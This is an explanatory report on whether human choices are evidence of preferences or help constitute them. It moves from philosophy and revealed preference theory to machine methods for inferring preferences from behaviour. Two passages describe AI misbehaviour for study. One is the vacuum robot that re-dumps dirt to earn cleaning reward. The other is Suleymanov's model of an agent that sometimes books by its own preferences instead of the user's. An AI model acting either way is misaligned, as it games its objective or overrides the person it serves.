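# Are human choices evidence of preferences, or do they partly constitute them?

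## Three ways a choice can relate to a preference

People usually explain choices by preferences. Someone takes the train because she prefers it to driving, and a friend who sees this infers her preference. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the preference always comes first or whether choosing sometimes helps to create the preference it seems to reveal. A choice here means the selection of one option from those available, with or without deliberation. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) similarly describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations.

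Ana must decide whether to take a job in another city. The new job pays more and the work is more interesting, but staying would keep her ten minutes from her sister and near old friends. She has a preference model, a system that predicts which option a person would choose or rank higher. It has correctly predicted every recorded choice she has made, from groceries to flats, and it now predicts that she will take the job. Ana has not yet made up her mind. What, if anything, is left for her to do?

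She could look up the prediction, send the acceptance and avoid a week of worry. Whether she would lose anything by doing so depends on how her own choice would have related to her preference.

### Evidence, cause and constitution

A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. The air would be at 20 degrees even if nobody measured it, and a faulty thermometer can give the wrong figure. Exercise, by contrast, causes fitness. Running three times a week makes a person fitter after a month or two, but the fitness is distinct from the running. It lasts for a while after the running stops, and two people who run the same distance may gain different amounts of it.

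Signing a contract to sell a house illustrates a third relation, because the signatures are part of what makes the contract, along with the written terms. In England and Wales, the *Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989* requires a contract for the sale of land to be in writing, to include all the terms the parties have expressly agreed, and to be signed by or on behalf of each party. (The original text exempts certain short leases and public auctions.) Before the parties sign, there is no contract for a signature to be evidence of, and signing does not start a process that produces one weeks later. The Act also allows someone else to sign for Ana, so an act can be indispensable to her contract without being her own. It is much less obvious that anyone could form a preference on her behalf.

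Philosophers call this third relation constitution. Dasgupta (2017), in *Constitutive Explanation*, introduces it with two answers to the question of why there is a table here. "Someone put it there yesterday" gives the causal history, while "Pieces of wood are arranged table-wise" describes what the table's being there consists in. Both answers can be true without competing.

In *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, Ylikoski gives two differences that help distinguish causation from constitution. Unlike constitution, causation takes time and relates things that exist separately from each other. Ylikoski asks three questions about a fragile glass: how it became fragile, what makes it fragile, and why it broke. Only the second is constitutive, and its answer is the glass's molecular structure. The same questions apply to Ana: how she came to prefer the new job, what makes it true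 that she prefers it, and why she accepted. A biographer could answer the first and third in great detail without answering the second. The glass's molecules are there all along, so the signature is a closer comparison for a decision that settles a preference at a particular moment.

One act can stand in more than one of these relations. Ana's signature helps make a contract, and ten years later a court may treat it as evidence that she made one. So the preference model's perfect record shows that Ana's choices are predictable, but not that her preferences existed before she chose. An estate agent can likewise predict that a couple will sign a contract, even though the contract doesn't exist until they sign.

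### Four views of Ana's decision

On the evidential view, preferences exist before the choice, and the choice is a more or less reliable sign of them. Ana then already ranks one life above the other, though she may not know which. She spends her week of deliberation trying to find out, and the model may have identified her ranking before she did. If she accepts in a panic an hour before the deadline, or because she wrongly believes that her present firm is about to close, her acceptance is poor evidence of how she ranks the two jobs. The evidential view fits naturally with mentalism, which Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define as the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, on a par with electrons and other things that science cannot observe directly. But mentalism does not entail the evidential view, because a state of mind can be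 real and still come into existence only when the person chooses.

On the behaviourist view, a preference is just a pattern in actual or possible choices. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, the idea behind revealed preference theory. If only actual choices count, and Ana has never faced this pair of options, then nothing yet makes it true that she prefers the job. If possible choices count too, and she would take the job if she had to answer now, then she already prefers it, and a good enough model could be used to identify her preference today. Many behaviourists add that preferences do not cause choices, so "because she preferred it" would describe her acceptance without explaining it.

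*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) concedes that behaviourists must appeal to some mental states to describe the options a person chooses between, but argues that preference itself can still be understood in terms of behaviour. A persistent difficulty for this view, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, is that people seem to have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as winning one lottery prize or another. Ana, for example, may well prefer that the other city had milder winters, though she cannot choose its weather.

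On the causal view, choosing an option changes how much the person later prefers it. If this is right, then a month after accepting the new job, Ana may rank it further above her old life than she would have if her firm had simply transferred her. New colleagues and a new flat will change her tastes in either case, so a fair test has to separate the effect of choosing the job from the effect of having it. The causal view leaves open whether she has a preference now, but it implies that a model of her preferences that is accurate today may need correcting after she decides, and that she could end up endorsing whichever decision she made.

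On the constitutive view, choosing is part of what makes it true that the person prefers, values or has most reason to take the option. Applied to preferences, this means that before Ana decides there may be no fact about which life she prefers, and so no preference for the model to find, even if it can forecast her choice. The economist James Buchanan held a view of this sort. In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, he criticises economists who suppose that a designer who knew everyone's utility functions (numerical representations of their preferences) and constraints could reproduce the results of a market by decree. He denied that people maximise functions that exist independently of their choices. An observer can describe a finished series of decisions as if the person had been maximising something, but in Buchanan's words these functions are "generated in the choosing process"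 (quoted in the Online Library of Liberty's *Portrait of James M. Buchanan*). Rizzo (2014), in an appreciation of Buchanan, describes choosing over time as a process of invention. Observed choices alone cannot show whether Buchanan was right, because a finished series of choices looks the same whether or not a function existed beforehand.

There are four views but only three relations because the behaviourist and constitutive views both hold that preferences depend on choices. They disagree about what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that it is only a pattern of choices. On the constitutive view, it can be a real state of mind that Ana's choosing helps to make up and that she can later act against.

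Ana's indecision could reflect different kinds of gap in her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes such gaps by whether anything could fill them. If a gap is uniquely resolvable, the person already has a complete ranking that introspection or observation would uncover. If it is multiply resolvable, more than one ranking could fill it, and which one will result is undetermined. The evidential view needs Ana's gap to be of the first kind, while the constitutive view allows for the second. Other gaps are irresolvable, as when someone cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If Ana's gap is irresolvable, she will still have to answer the letter, but she will have no preference before or after she chooses.

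### Preference and its neighbours

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four ordinary uses of "prefer" and "preference". His dog prefers ground beef to dry food in the sense of enjoying it more. A politician such as Margaret Thatcher, who prefers one policy to another, judges it to be better. A hiring rule that gives "preference" to some applicants favours them, whatever anyone thinks of their merits. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad wants to know only which one she chooses. Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations, meaning judgements that compare options on every consideration the person finds relevant. This report uses "preference" in a sense close to that one, whereas the behaviourist's sense is closer to the waiter's.

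| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A ranking of one option above another, all things considered | Taking everything into account, Ana ranks the new job above staying |
| Desire | Wanting something, with no comparison needed | Ana wants to live by the sea |
| Liking | Enjoying something, or enjoying it more than something else | Ana enjoys site visits more than desk work |
| Value judgement | A judgement that something is good or better, in some respect or overall | Ana thinks it more worthwhile to design hospitals than car parks |
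| Value | Something a person treats as important across many choices | Ana treats closeness to her family as important |
| Reason | A consideration that counts in favour of an option, whether or not the person has noticed it | Ana's sister will soon need help with a baby, which counts in favour of staying |
| Intention | The state of being settled on doing something, which then guides further planning | Ana has resolved to accept and starts looking for flats |

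Hausman's account also helps clarify the word "constructed", which causes trouble in this debate. He observes that someone whose partial evaluations conflict has to adjudicate between them to construct a total ranking. Suppose Ana does this on Wednesday and accepts the job on Friday. Her acceptance is evidence of a ranking she built two days earlier, so the evidential view is right about Friday. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should treat human preferences, holds that people construct preferences through interaction, so a system designed to satisfy those preferences becomes part of the process that generates them. A defender of the causal view could accept that too. The constitutive view requires the stronger claim that the choice itself partly constitutes the preference.

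### Choices that make reasons

Promising is a familiar example of an act that creates a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) opens with a case in which Brody accepts Susan's offer to sell him a canoe, and their choices together change their legal rights and duties. The entry also discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's theory that a promise is a moral invention that lets people create an obligation where none existed. If Ana promises her new employer that she will start in September, she has a new reason to go, but she may still prefer to stay because the promise hasn't changed her preference.

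A choice could also constitute a preference without settling what the chooser has most reason to do. Suppose Ana could make it true that she prefers the job by accepting it on a whim. It would not follow that she has most reason to take it, because her sister's need for help would count as much as before. Authors in this debate often defend only one of these claims. Buchanan's thesis concerns utility functions, and someone can accept it while holding that reasons don't depend on anyone's choices. Fried's thesis concerns obligations and doesn't depend on a theory of where preferences come from.

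David Hume was an early critic of the claim about reasons. He was troubled that an obligation should arise from mere will, and he compared promising to transubstantiation, the doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. The philosopher David Owens replies that a person who receives a promise has an interest in holding some authority over the person who makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contract law notes that this reply may assume the authority it is meant to explain. Ana's private decision to move is a harder case because nobody receives it. Anyone who agrees with the philosopher Ruth Chang that a person can create a reason for herself simply by committing to an option therefore needs an argument that does not rely on promises.

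Values differ again, because they extend over many decisions. One evening with her sister does not make closeness to family one of Ana's values, but years of choosing such evenings over other options might help make it one. Each of those choices could still be evidence of a preference Ana already had.

### Combining the views

The same account need not apply to every choice. Ana has eaten both the lemon tart and the chocolate cake at her local restaurant dozens of times, so when she orders the tart, her order very probably reflects a preference she already had. The job choice is different because she has never lived in the other city and has no settled rate at which she trades interesting work against time with her sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences draws a similar contrast between choosing a piece of candy and choosing one's higher education, which depends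 on what the person believes will come of the choice and how she evaluates those consequences. The contrast is part of an argument against reducing preferences to choices, and it leaves open whether a student has finished ranking the options before she picks one. The constitutive view is most likely to be true of unfamiliar and complicated choices, but even then a person can complete her ranking before she chooses.

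A single choice can also fit several views at once. Ana's acceptance might settle a ranking that had been open, strengthen that ranking over the following months, and give her friends good evidence of what matters to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends a similar combination. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so their preferences are informative about them. On this view, Ana's choice could help to make her preference and still be evidence of her values, though not of an earlier preference.

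If dessert and career choices call for different accounts, the model's record is weaker evidence than it seems. It mostly covers groceries and evenings out, where the evidential view is most plausible. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that revealed preferences provide reliable information only about choices people encounter in real life, and Ana has never before had to weigh her career against living near her sister. The model may well be right again on Friday, but that would not settle whether she already preferred the job on Thursday.

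## Reading preferences off choices in economics

The preference model that predicts Ana's choices relies on a kind of inference that economists formalised in the 1930s. At the time, economists explained purchases by supposing that each person ranks bundles of goods and buys the highest-ranked one she can afford. But most of them thought utility could not be measured, and Samuelson worried that this weakened the basis of economics. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts that Samuelson's 1938 paper aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis". Samuelson wanted to derive the theory's predictions about demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. This reversed the order of explanation in older theories, which, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes them, started from preference and derived choice from it.

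### The weak axiom

Economists call the basic restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person buys bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B, she reveals a preference for A over B. To satisfy the axiom, she must then never buy B when she can afford A. Let p·A be the cost of A at prices p, and suppose she buys A at prices p and B at prices q. If p·B ≤ p·A, meaning she could have afforded B when she bought A, the axiom requires that q·A > q·B, meaning A cost more than she spent when she bought B.

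Suppose a shopper spends her whole budget on bread and wine. In week 1 a loaf costs 1 and a bottle costs 2. In week 2 the price of wine rises to 3, but she has more money to spend.

| Bundle | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 6 loaves, 2 bottles | 10 (she buys this) | 12 |
| B: 2 loaves, 4 bottles | 10 | 14 (she buys this) |

In week 1 both bundles cost 10 and she buys A, which reveals a preference for A over B. In week 2 she buys B for 14 although A costs only 12, which reveals a preference for B over A. Her purchases violate the axiom. Indifference between the bundles would not explain them, because in week 2 she could have spent her 14 on 8 loaves and 2 bottles, which is A with two extra loaves. If she ranked A and B equally and liked having more bread, she would have bought that.

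Her taste may have changed between the two weeks, or she may have misread the price of the wine. Nobody can tell which from the purchases alone. If she kept buying wine at the higher price for a year, a change of taste would look more likely, but only to someone who already assumes that tastes last longer than slips of attention. Someone who defines her preferences by her actual purchases also can't call the week 2 purchase a mistake, because that would mean it departed from what she wanted.

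Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Dietrich and List discuss his example of a dinner guest who likes large apples. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. He appears to prefer medium to small and then small to medium, but both times he is following the same rule, that a polite guest doesn't take the biggest apple on offer.

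Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger set of restrictions on choices has the same implications for demand as the utility theory Samuelson had hoped to replace. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases passes a generalised consistency test, then some utility function exists that each purchase maximises, and he showed how to construct one. Our shopper would have passed if she had bought 8 loaves and 2 bottles in week 2, because that bundle would have cost 12 in week 1, more than she spent. But a function that fits her purchases does not show that she had a ranking when she made them.

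### What does a preference ordering describe?

Economists use these functions to predict choices not yet observed, and can do so without agreeing on what the functions describe. Dietrich and List separate two claims that both go by the name of revealed preference. The first is that economists should rely only on evidence about choices. The second is that they should not treat preferences as anything real beyond choices and their patterns. Only the second is behaviourist. Someone can accept the first and still think, as the word "revealed" suggests, that choices are evidence of a state of mind that causes them.

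The best-known behaviourist statement is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). Dietrich and List read them as holding that only choices can test an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choices are equivalent. Dietrich and List answer that a theory's content usually goes beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. The evidence available to a science can also change, as when physicists detected the Higgs boson long after postulating it.

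Dietrich and List argue for mentalism from three premises. The first is that the best economic theories of decision-making posit things that play the role of preferences and beliefs. The second is that researchers in any normal science provisionally treat what their best theories posit as real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The third is that economics is a normal science. They conclude that economists should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real mental states. A behaviourist will probably reject the first premise, saying that a utility function summarises choices and doesn't stand for anything that motivates them. Guala, in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), takes a position in between. He argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and could be produced by many different mechanisms. On his account, people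 can use "prefers" correctly without knowing the mechanism, much as they can use "fragile" without knowing anything about molecules.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the mentalist account from his earlier book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. He points out that when economists explain a person's choices, they derive her preferences among actions from her preferences among the possible consequences and her beliefs about how likely each consequence is. If preferences covered only actions, every explanation would have the form "David chose it because he preferred it". For a behaviourist, who equates preference with choice, this would mean that David chose it because he chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that this kind of objection assumes the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist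 account, scientists explain events by bringing many of them under a few patterns, so one ranking that covers hundreds of purchases could explain them without being their cause.

Thoma defends revealed preference more moderately than Gul and Pesendorfer do. One attraction of the behavioural reading is that an economist can apply the same model to a shopper who deliberates and to one who acts from habit. Thoma also argues, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), that people often lack the mental states that mentalists need. In her example, someone drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to describe the options in more detail, for instance as "tea before an important meeting". But on the ordinary day the drinker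 just fancied a coffee, and she never compared having coffee without a meeting to having tea before one.

Beck responds that a preference need not be conscious and could be the whole mechanism that leads the drinker to coffee on ordinary days and to tea before meetings. If an economist had watched her only on ordinary days, a function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit every observed choice but misdescribe the mechanism, so the mentalist reading adds something to the record of choices. Beck's reply defends mentalism against the example, but a mechanism that the drinker may know nothing about is very different from the judgement Ana is trying to reach. If Thoma is right that people rarely form detailed rankings, her argument also counts against the evidential view, because a choice cannot be evidence of a ranking that the person never formed.

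### Choices that rest on mistaken beliefs

In an example from Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what she will choose to eat. Beck uses this example to illustrate the argument from belief.

1. If a preference is only a pattern in choices, then someone with a full record of a person's choices can work out her preferences without knowing anything about her beliefs.
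2. People with different preferences can make the same choices if their beliefs differ. Sam took the wasabi, and so would someone who loves it.
3. So a full record of choices does not settle what a person prefers.
4. So a preference is not only a pattern in choices.

A longer record of choices would reveal some false beliefs but not others. A behaviourist might point out that it would soon distinguish Sam from the wasabi lover, because Sam won't take a second spoonful. But a vegetarian who never learns that his favourite soup contains beef stock may order it every week for twenty years.

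Thoma handles such cases by setting two conditions on how economists describe the options. A description must fit what the person believes about the options and their consequences, and it must include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the person's choice. Under these conditions, Sam chose what she took to be avocado, and the vegetarian has spent twenty years choosing what he takes to be meatless soup. Described this way, their choices are no longer misleading evidence of what they prefer.

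Critics object that this concedes too much. Guala holds that behaviourists who appeal to beliefs bring back the psychology they meant to eliminate. Beck challenges Thoma's second condition, asking why a description should include the features that would change the person's choice and leave out the rest. The obvious answer is that the person's preferences respond to those features, but then Thoma has tacitly relied on preferences. This objection works better against behaviourism as an explanation of choice than as a definition of preference. Whether a feature would change someone's choice is a fact about behaviour, at least once their beliefs are known, and Thoma can use that fact without explaining why it is true.

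### Choosing against a preference

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, argued that people may choose against their preferences. Suppose during a drought a man would most like his neighbours to save water while he keeps his own lawn green. His hose would make no noticeable difference to the reservoir, but he leaves it off because he thinks nobody should exempt himself. An economist who assumes that people always prefer what they choose would record a preference for a brown lawn. If the man prefers the green lawn and is obeying a rule instead, then choices do not always reveal preferences.

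Hausman would dispute that description of the man. A total comparative evaluation includes the man's moral commitments along with everything else that motivates him. He would enjoy the green lawn more, but all things considered, he prefers to leave the hose off. On this view, Sen's argument shows that choices are poor evidence of what a person would enjoy or what would benefit him. That is a serious problem for economists who judge policies by whether people get what they choose, but it doesn't show that the man chose against his preference in Hausman's sense.

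Hausman's reply leaves very little room for anyone to act against a preference. Suppose Ana judges, all things considered, that she should ring her sister on Sunday evening, but watches television instead. If everything that moves her counts towards her preference, then she preferred to watch television that evening. This may be a harmless simplification when economists study how people buy cars, but someone who thinks that Ana's judgement was her preference, and that she failed to act on it, has to side with Sen.

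### Options nobody can offer

Ana is deciding whether to ask her new employer for a higher salary. If she asks, the employer will either agree or withdraw the offer, and Ana will have no say in which. She prefers the higher salary to losing the job, and whether she should ask depends partly on how strong that preference is. But if preferences exist only between options a person can choose between, she has no preference between these two outcomes. Hausman makes this objection using games in which one player's move determines what the other player can choose. Game theorists must assign each player utilities for outcomes that only the other player can select.

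The natural reply is to count hypothetical choices. If someone let Ana pick between the higher salary and losing the job, she would pick the salary. This works for salaries, but sometimes offering the choice would change the option. Ana might prefer that her colleagues vote her a prize of their own accord, but nobody can offer her that choice, because a prize she picked for herself would not be freely given. A behaviourist must also explain what makes it true today that Ana would choose one thing over another, whereas a mentalist can point to her present state of mind. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that the problem goes beyond odd cases, because standard economics itself has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

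### The pattern of choices and the act of deciding

Behaviourists tie preference closely to choice, but their view gives little support to the idea that Ana's decision will help to make her preference. If possible choices count, she already has the preference and deciding adds nothing to it. If only actual choices count, her acceptance is just one more entry in the record, and it would be the same entry whether she accepted on a whim or after a week of thought.

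On the constitutive view, by contrast, Ana's preference depends on her making the choice. Neither the goods she ends up with nor an accurate forecast shows whether she made it. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences may even depend on who chooses. A behaviourist could allow for that by including the chooser in the description of each option, but would still be describing a pattern of choices. On that account, someone who knew every choice Ana would make, under the right descriptions, would know all her preferences before she had decided anything.

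## Machines that infer preferences from behaviour

Computer scientists took up the economists' problem because they wanted machines to pursue goals that are hard to write down. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. A plausible reward function can encourage behaviour the programmer never wanted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best strategy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again.

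Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed methods for doing this on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal. Given a record of a taxi driver's routes, for example, an algorithm could look for the rewards for short trips, quiet streets and avoided tolls that would make those routes the best available. But far too many reward functions fit. If every action earns zero, for instance, every route is optimal, including the ones the driver avoids. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, but being able to pick one this way isn't evidence that the driver's preferences are so clear-cut.

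Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) describes an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. So a machine's success at a task doesn't show that it has identified what the expert wants. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) took a more cautious approach. They treated the expert's actions as evidence and calculated a probability for each candidate reward function, so that the machine could represent its uncertainty.

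### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the 2000 and the 2016 papers, has proposed building this uncertainty into a machine's goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, determined by the human's preferences. At the start, only the human knows those preferences. If the robot sees her make coffee every morning, for example, it should learn that she wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

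This arrangement gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can make two items of office supplies, after which a robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49, then working alone she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But suppose the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a paperclip, and assumes that she is making what she likes best. After seeing two paperclips, it will estimate the value of each at 0.75 on average and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her choice is then good evidence of her preferences, although she would have chosen differently if she were working alone.

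*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports how much teaching mattered when a human and a robot cooked together. They always prepared the correct recipe when the human taught without error and the robot expected this. When the robot expected the same teaching but the human acted as if alone and made random errors, they succeeded only 36% of the time. Giving the robot the right model of this behaviour raised success only to 48%, so most of the drop came from the lack of good teaching.

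The game assumes a strong form of the evidential view, in which the human's preferences are fixed before she acts and she knows what they are. Ana, who is still deciding about the job, doesn't know how she ranks her options, and there may be no ranking yet. A robot could question her all week and learn a great deal about her sister and her career, but she could not tell it which life she prefers.

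### Strong preferences and noisy choices

People don't always choose what they prefer, so these systems usually allow for error. The most common model in this field is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, multiplied by a number b. For two options, this gives the logistic choice rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

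Here uA and uB are the utilities of the options, and b measures how closely choices follow them. If b is zero, the person chooses at random. As b grows, she picks the option with the higher utility more reliably. Developers use the same rule to train language models on human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, and the developers fit a reward function that makes those picks likely. The same person may judge the same pair differently on another day.

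Suppose Ana picks the lemon tart over the chocolate cake 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so exp(b(uA − uB)) = 3, and b(uA − uB) is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Her choices determine this product, but not b or uA − uB separately.

| Explanation | uA − uB | b | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, noisy choosing | 2.20 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Weak preference, precise choosing | 0.11 | 10 | 75% |

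Observing another thousand dinners would make the 75% estimate more accurate but wouldn't show which of the two explanations is right. Comparing different choices helps only if b stays the same. If Ana picks coffee over tea 90% of the time, the product is 2.20, twice as large as before. Her preference for coffee may be twice as strong as her preference for the tart, or she may just choose more carefully at breakfast.

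On the Boltzmann model, Ana still prefers the tart on the evenings when she orders the cake, and has made a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions an alternative, the random-utility model, in which utilities fluctuate and the person picks whichever option has the higher utility at the time. With suitable fluctuations, this model predicts exactly the same percentages without Ana ever making a mistake. Her orders alone can't show whether she has one stable preference or a slightly different one each evening.

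### Opposite preferences can fit the same behaviour

Suppose a machine could predict what Ana would do in every possible situation, so that it had nothing more to learn from watching her. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether such a machine could work out what she wants. Their argument has five steps.

1. Divide the person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases. The machine knows only the resulting policy, the full rule for what she does in each situation. An explanation fits if its planner and reward function together produce that policy.
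2. Every reward function fits some planner. For instance, a planner could ignore the reward function and produce Ana's policy regardless.
3. At least three simple pairs therefore fit any behaviour. A rational planner fits if R gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. An anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, fits with −R. A fixed policy fits with no reward at all.
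4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these pairs out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. Each of the three pairs needs only that program and a few extra lines.
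5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Reversing both its planner and its reward function gives an explanation of about the same length, on which she wants the opposite.

Ana visits her sister every Sunday. She may enjoy the visits and plan well, hate them and choose what she least wants, or have no preference and follow a routine. Nobody would take the last two explanations seriously, but her behaviour doesn't rule them out, even if we favour simpler explanations.

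The fourth step holds only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild condition. The claim that the reasonable explanation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that human biases are complicated, such as an anchoring effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even if the conjecture is false, an explanation and its reverse are about equally long, and that alone would make a machine's conclusions useless.

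A behaviourist could reply that only the first pair describes preferences, because Ana's preferences are defined by what she would choose. This definition breaks the tie, but it again implies that Ana can never choose mistakenly. A machine meant to help her avoid mistakes has to distinguish them from her preferences.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

People constantly judge what others want, and they often reach the same judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observed behaviour alone, and a machine would need some of them too.

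The logistic rule contains one such assumption. If b is positive, people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the anti-rational planner. But the rule treats errors as random. If Ana keeps choosing flats with long commutes because she always underestimates how tiring the commute will be, a machine using the rule will infer that she doesn't mind commuting.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. Under this assumption, habits make sense as a way to save planning effort, and a machine can learn a person's goals even from failed plans. The machine would also give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. This seems more promising than relying on simplicity alone, though the paper claims only that it may avoid the problem.

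Information about how a person decides could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want to win money and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This would be harder to check in a human, because researchers would first have to know which brain processes represent the cards and which represent Bob.

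### An AI agent that chooses for someone

An AI agent that chooses for a person raises a related problem, because it may have preferences of its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks when an outsider could tell the two sets of preferences apart. He assumes that the person and the agent each follow the Luce rule, under which every option has a positive weight and is chosen with probability equal to its share of the total weight. For two options, this is equivalent to the logistic rule. In his model, the agent uses the person's weights with probability α and its own otherwise.

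Suppose Ana's agent books her travel and follows her weights half the time.

| | Train | Coach | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Agent's own weights | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Bookings when only train and coach are available | 50% | 50% | – |
| Bookings when all three are available | 17.5% | 32.5% | 50% |

Adding the plane changes the ratio of train to coach bookings from 1:1 to roughly 1:2. When the agent follows Ana's weights, it mostly books the plane, so most of the remaining bookings reflect its own preference for coaches. A single Luce rule can't produce this change, because it keeps the ratio between any two options the same whatever else is on offer. Suleymanov proves that, when such shifts occur, someone who also observes the person's own choices can calculate α and both sets of weights, up to a change of scale.

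Someone who sees only the agent's bookings can learn less. With at least four options, they can almost always recover two sets of weights, but they can't tell which set is Ana's, because swapping the labels and replacing α with 1 − α predicts the same bookings. If the agent always follows Ana, they can't learn anything about the agent's own preferences, which could be the opposite of hers.

The result depends on Ana's preferences being stable and her choices following the Luce rule. People may violate the rule for reasons such as politeness, like Sen's dinner guest, who takes the medium apple only when a larger one is on the plate. If Ana chose like that, her agent's bookings might shift because the agent had copied her habits faithfully.

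### How well do models predict individuals?

A model can predict a population accurately and still predict its individual members poorly. Suppose 60% of people in Ana's position would take the job. A model that assigned "take it" at random to 60% of them would match the overall split exactly, but on average only 52% of its predictions about individuals would be correct.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures how accurately its system predicts the behaviour of groups. The system uses no interviews or individual records. On opinion surveys, its predicted distributions of answers differed from the real ones by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so about 6% of the answers would have to change for the two to match. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about equally well. The system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the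 time, against 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

Digital twins are models of particular people. In an early study, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park and colleagues built them from interviews with 1,052 people. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the twins would match 68%. The study built the twins from what people said about themselves and tested them mostly on survey answers, so it doesn't show how well they would predict a decision like Ana's.

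Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) came closer to decisions of that kind in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They asked Americans to read pairs of life stories and say which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers started from 28 stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. Their weighted sample contained 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. Before the human results were published, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs of stories, with instructions to answer as an adult American.

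| Comparison | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | about 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.36 | about 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

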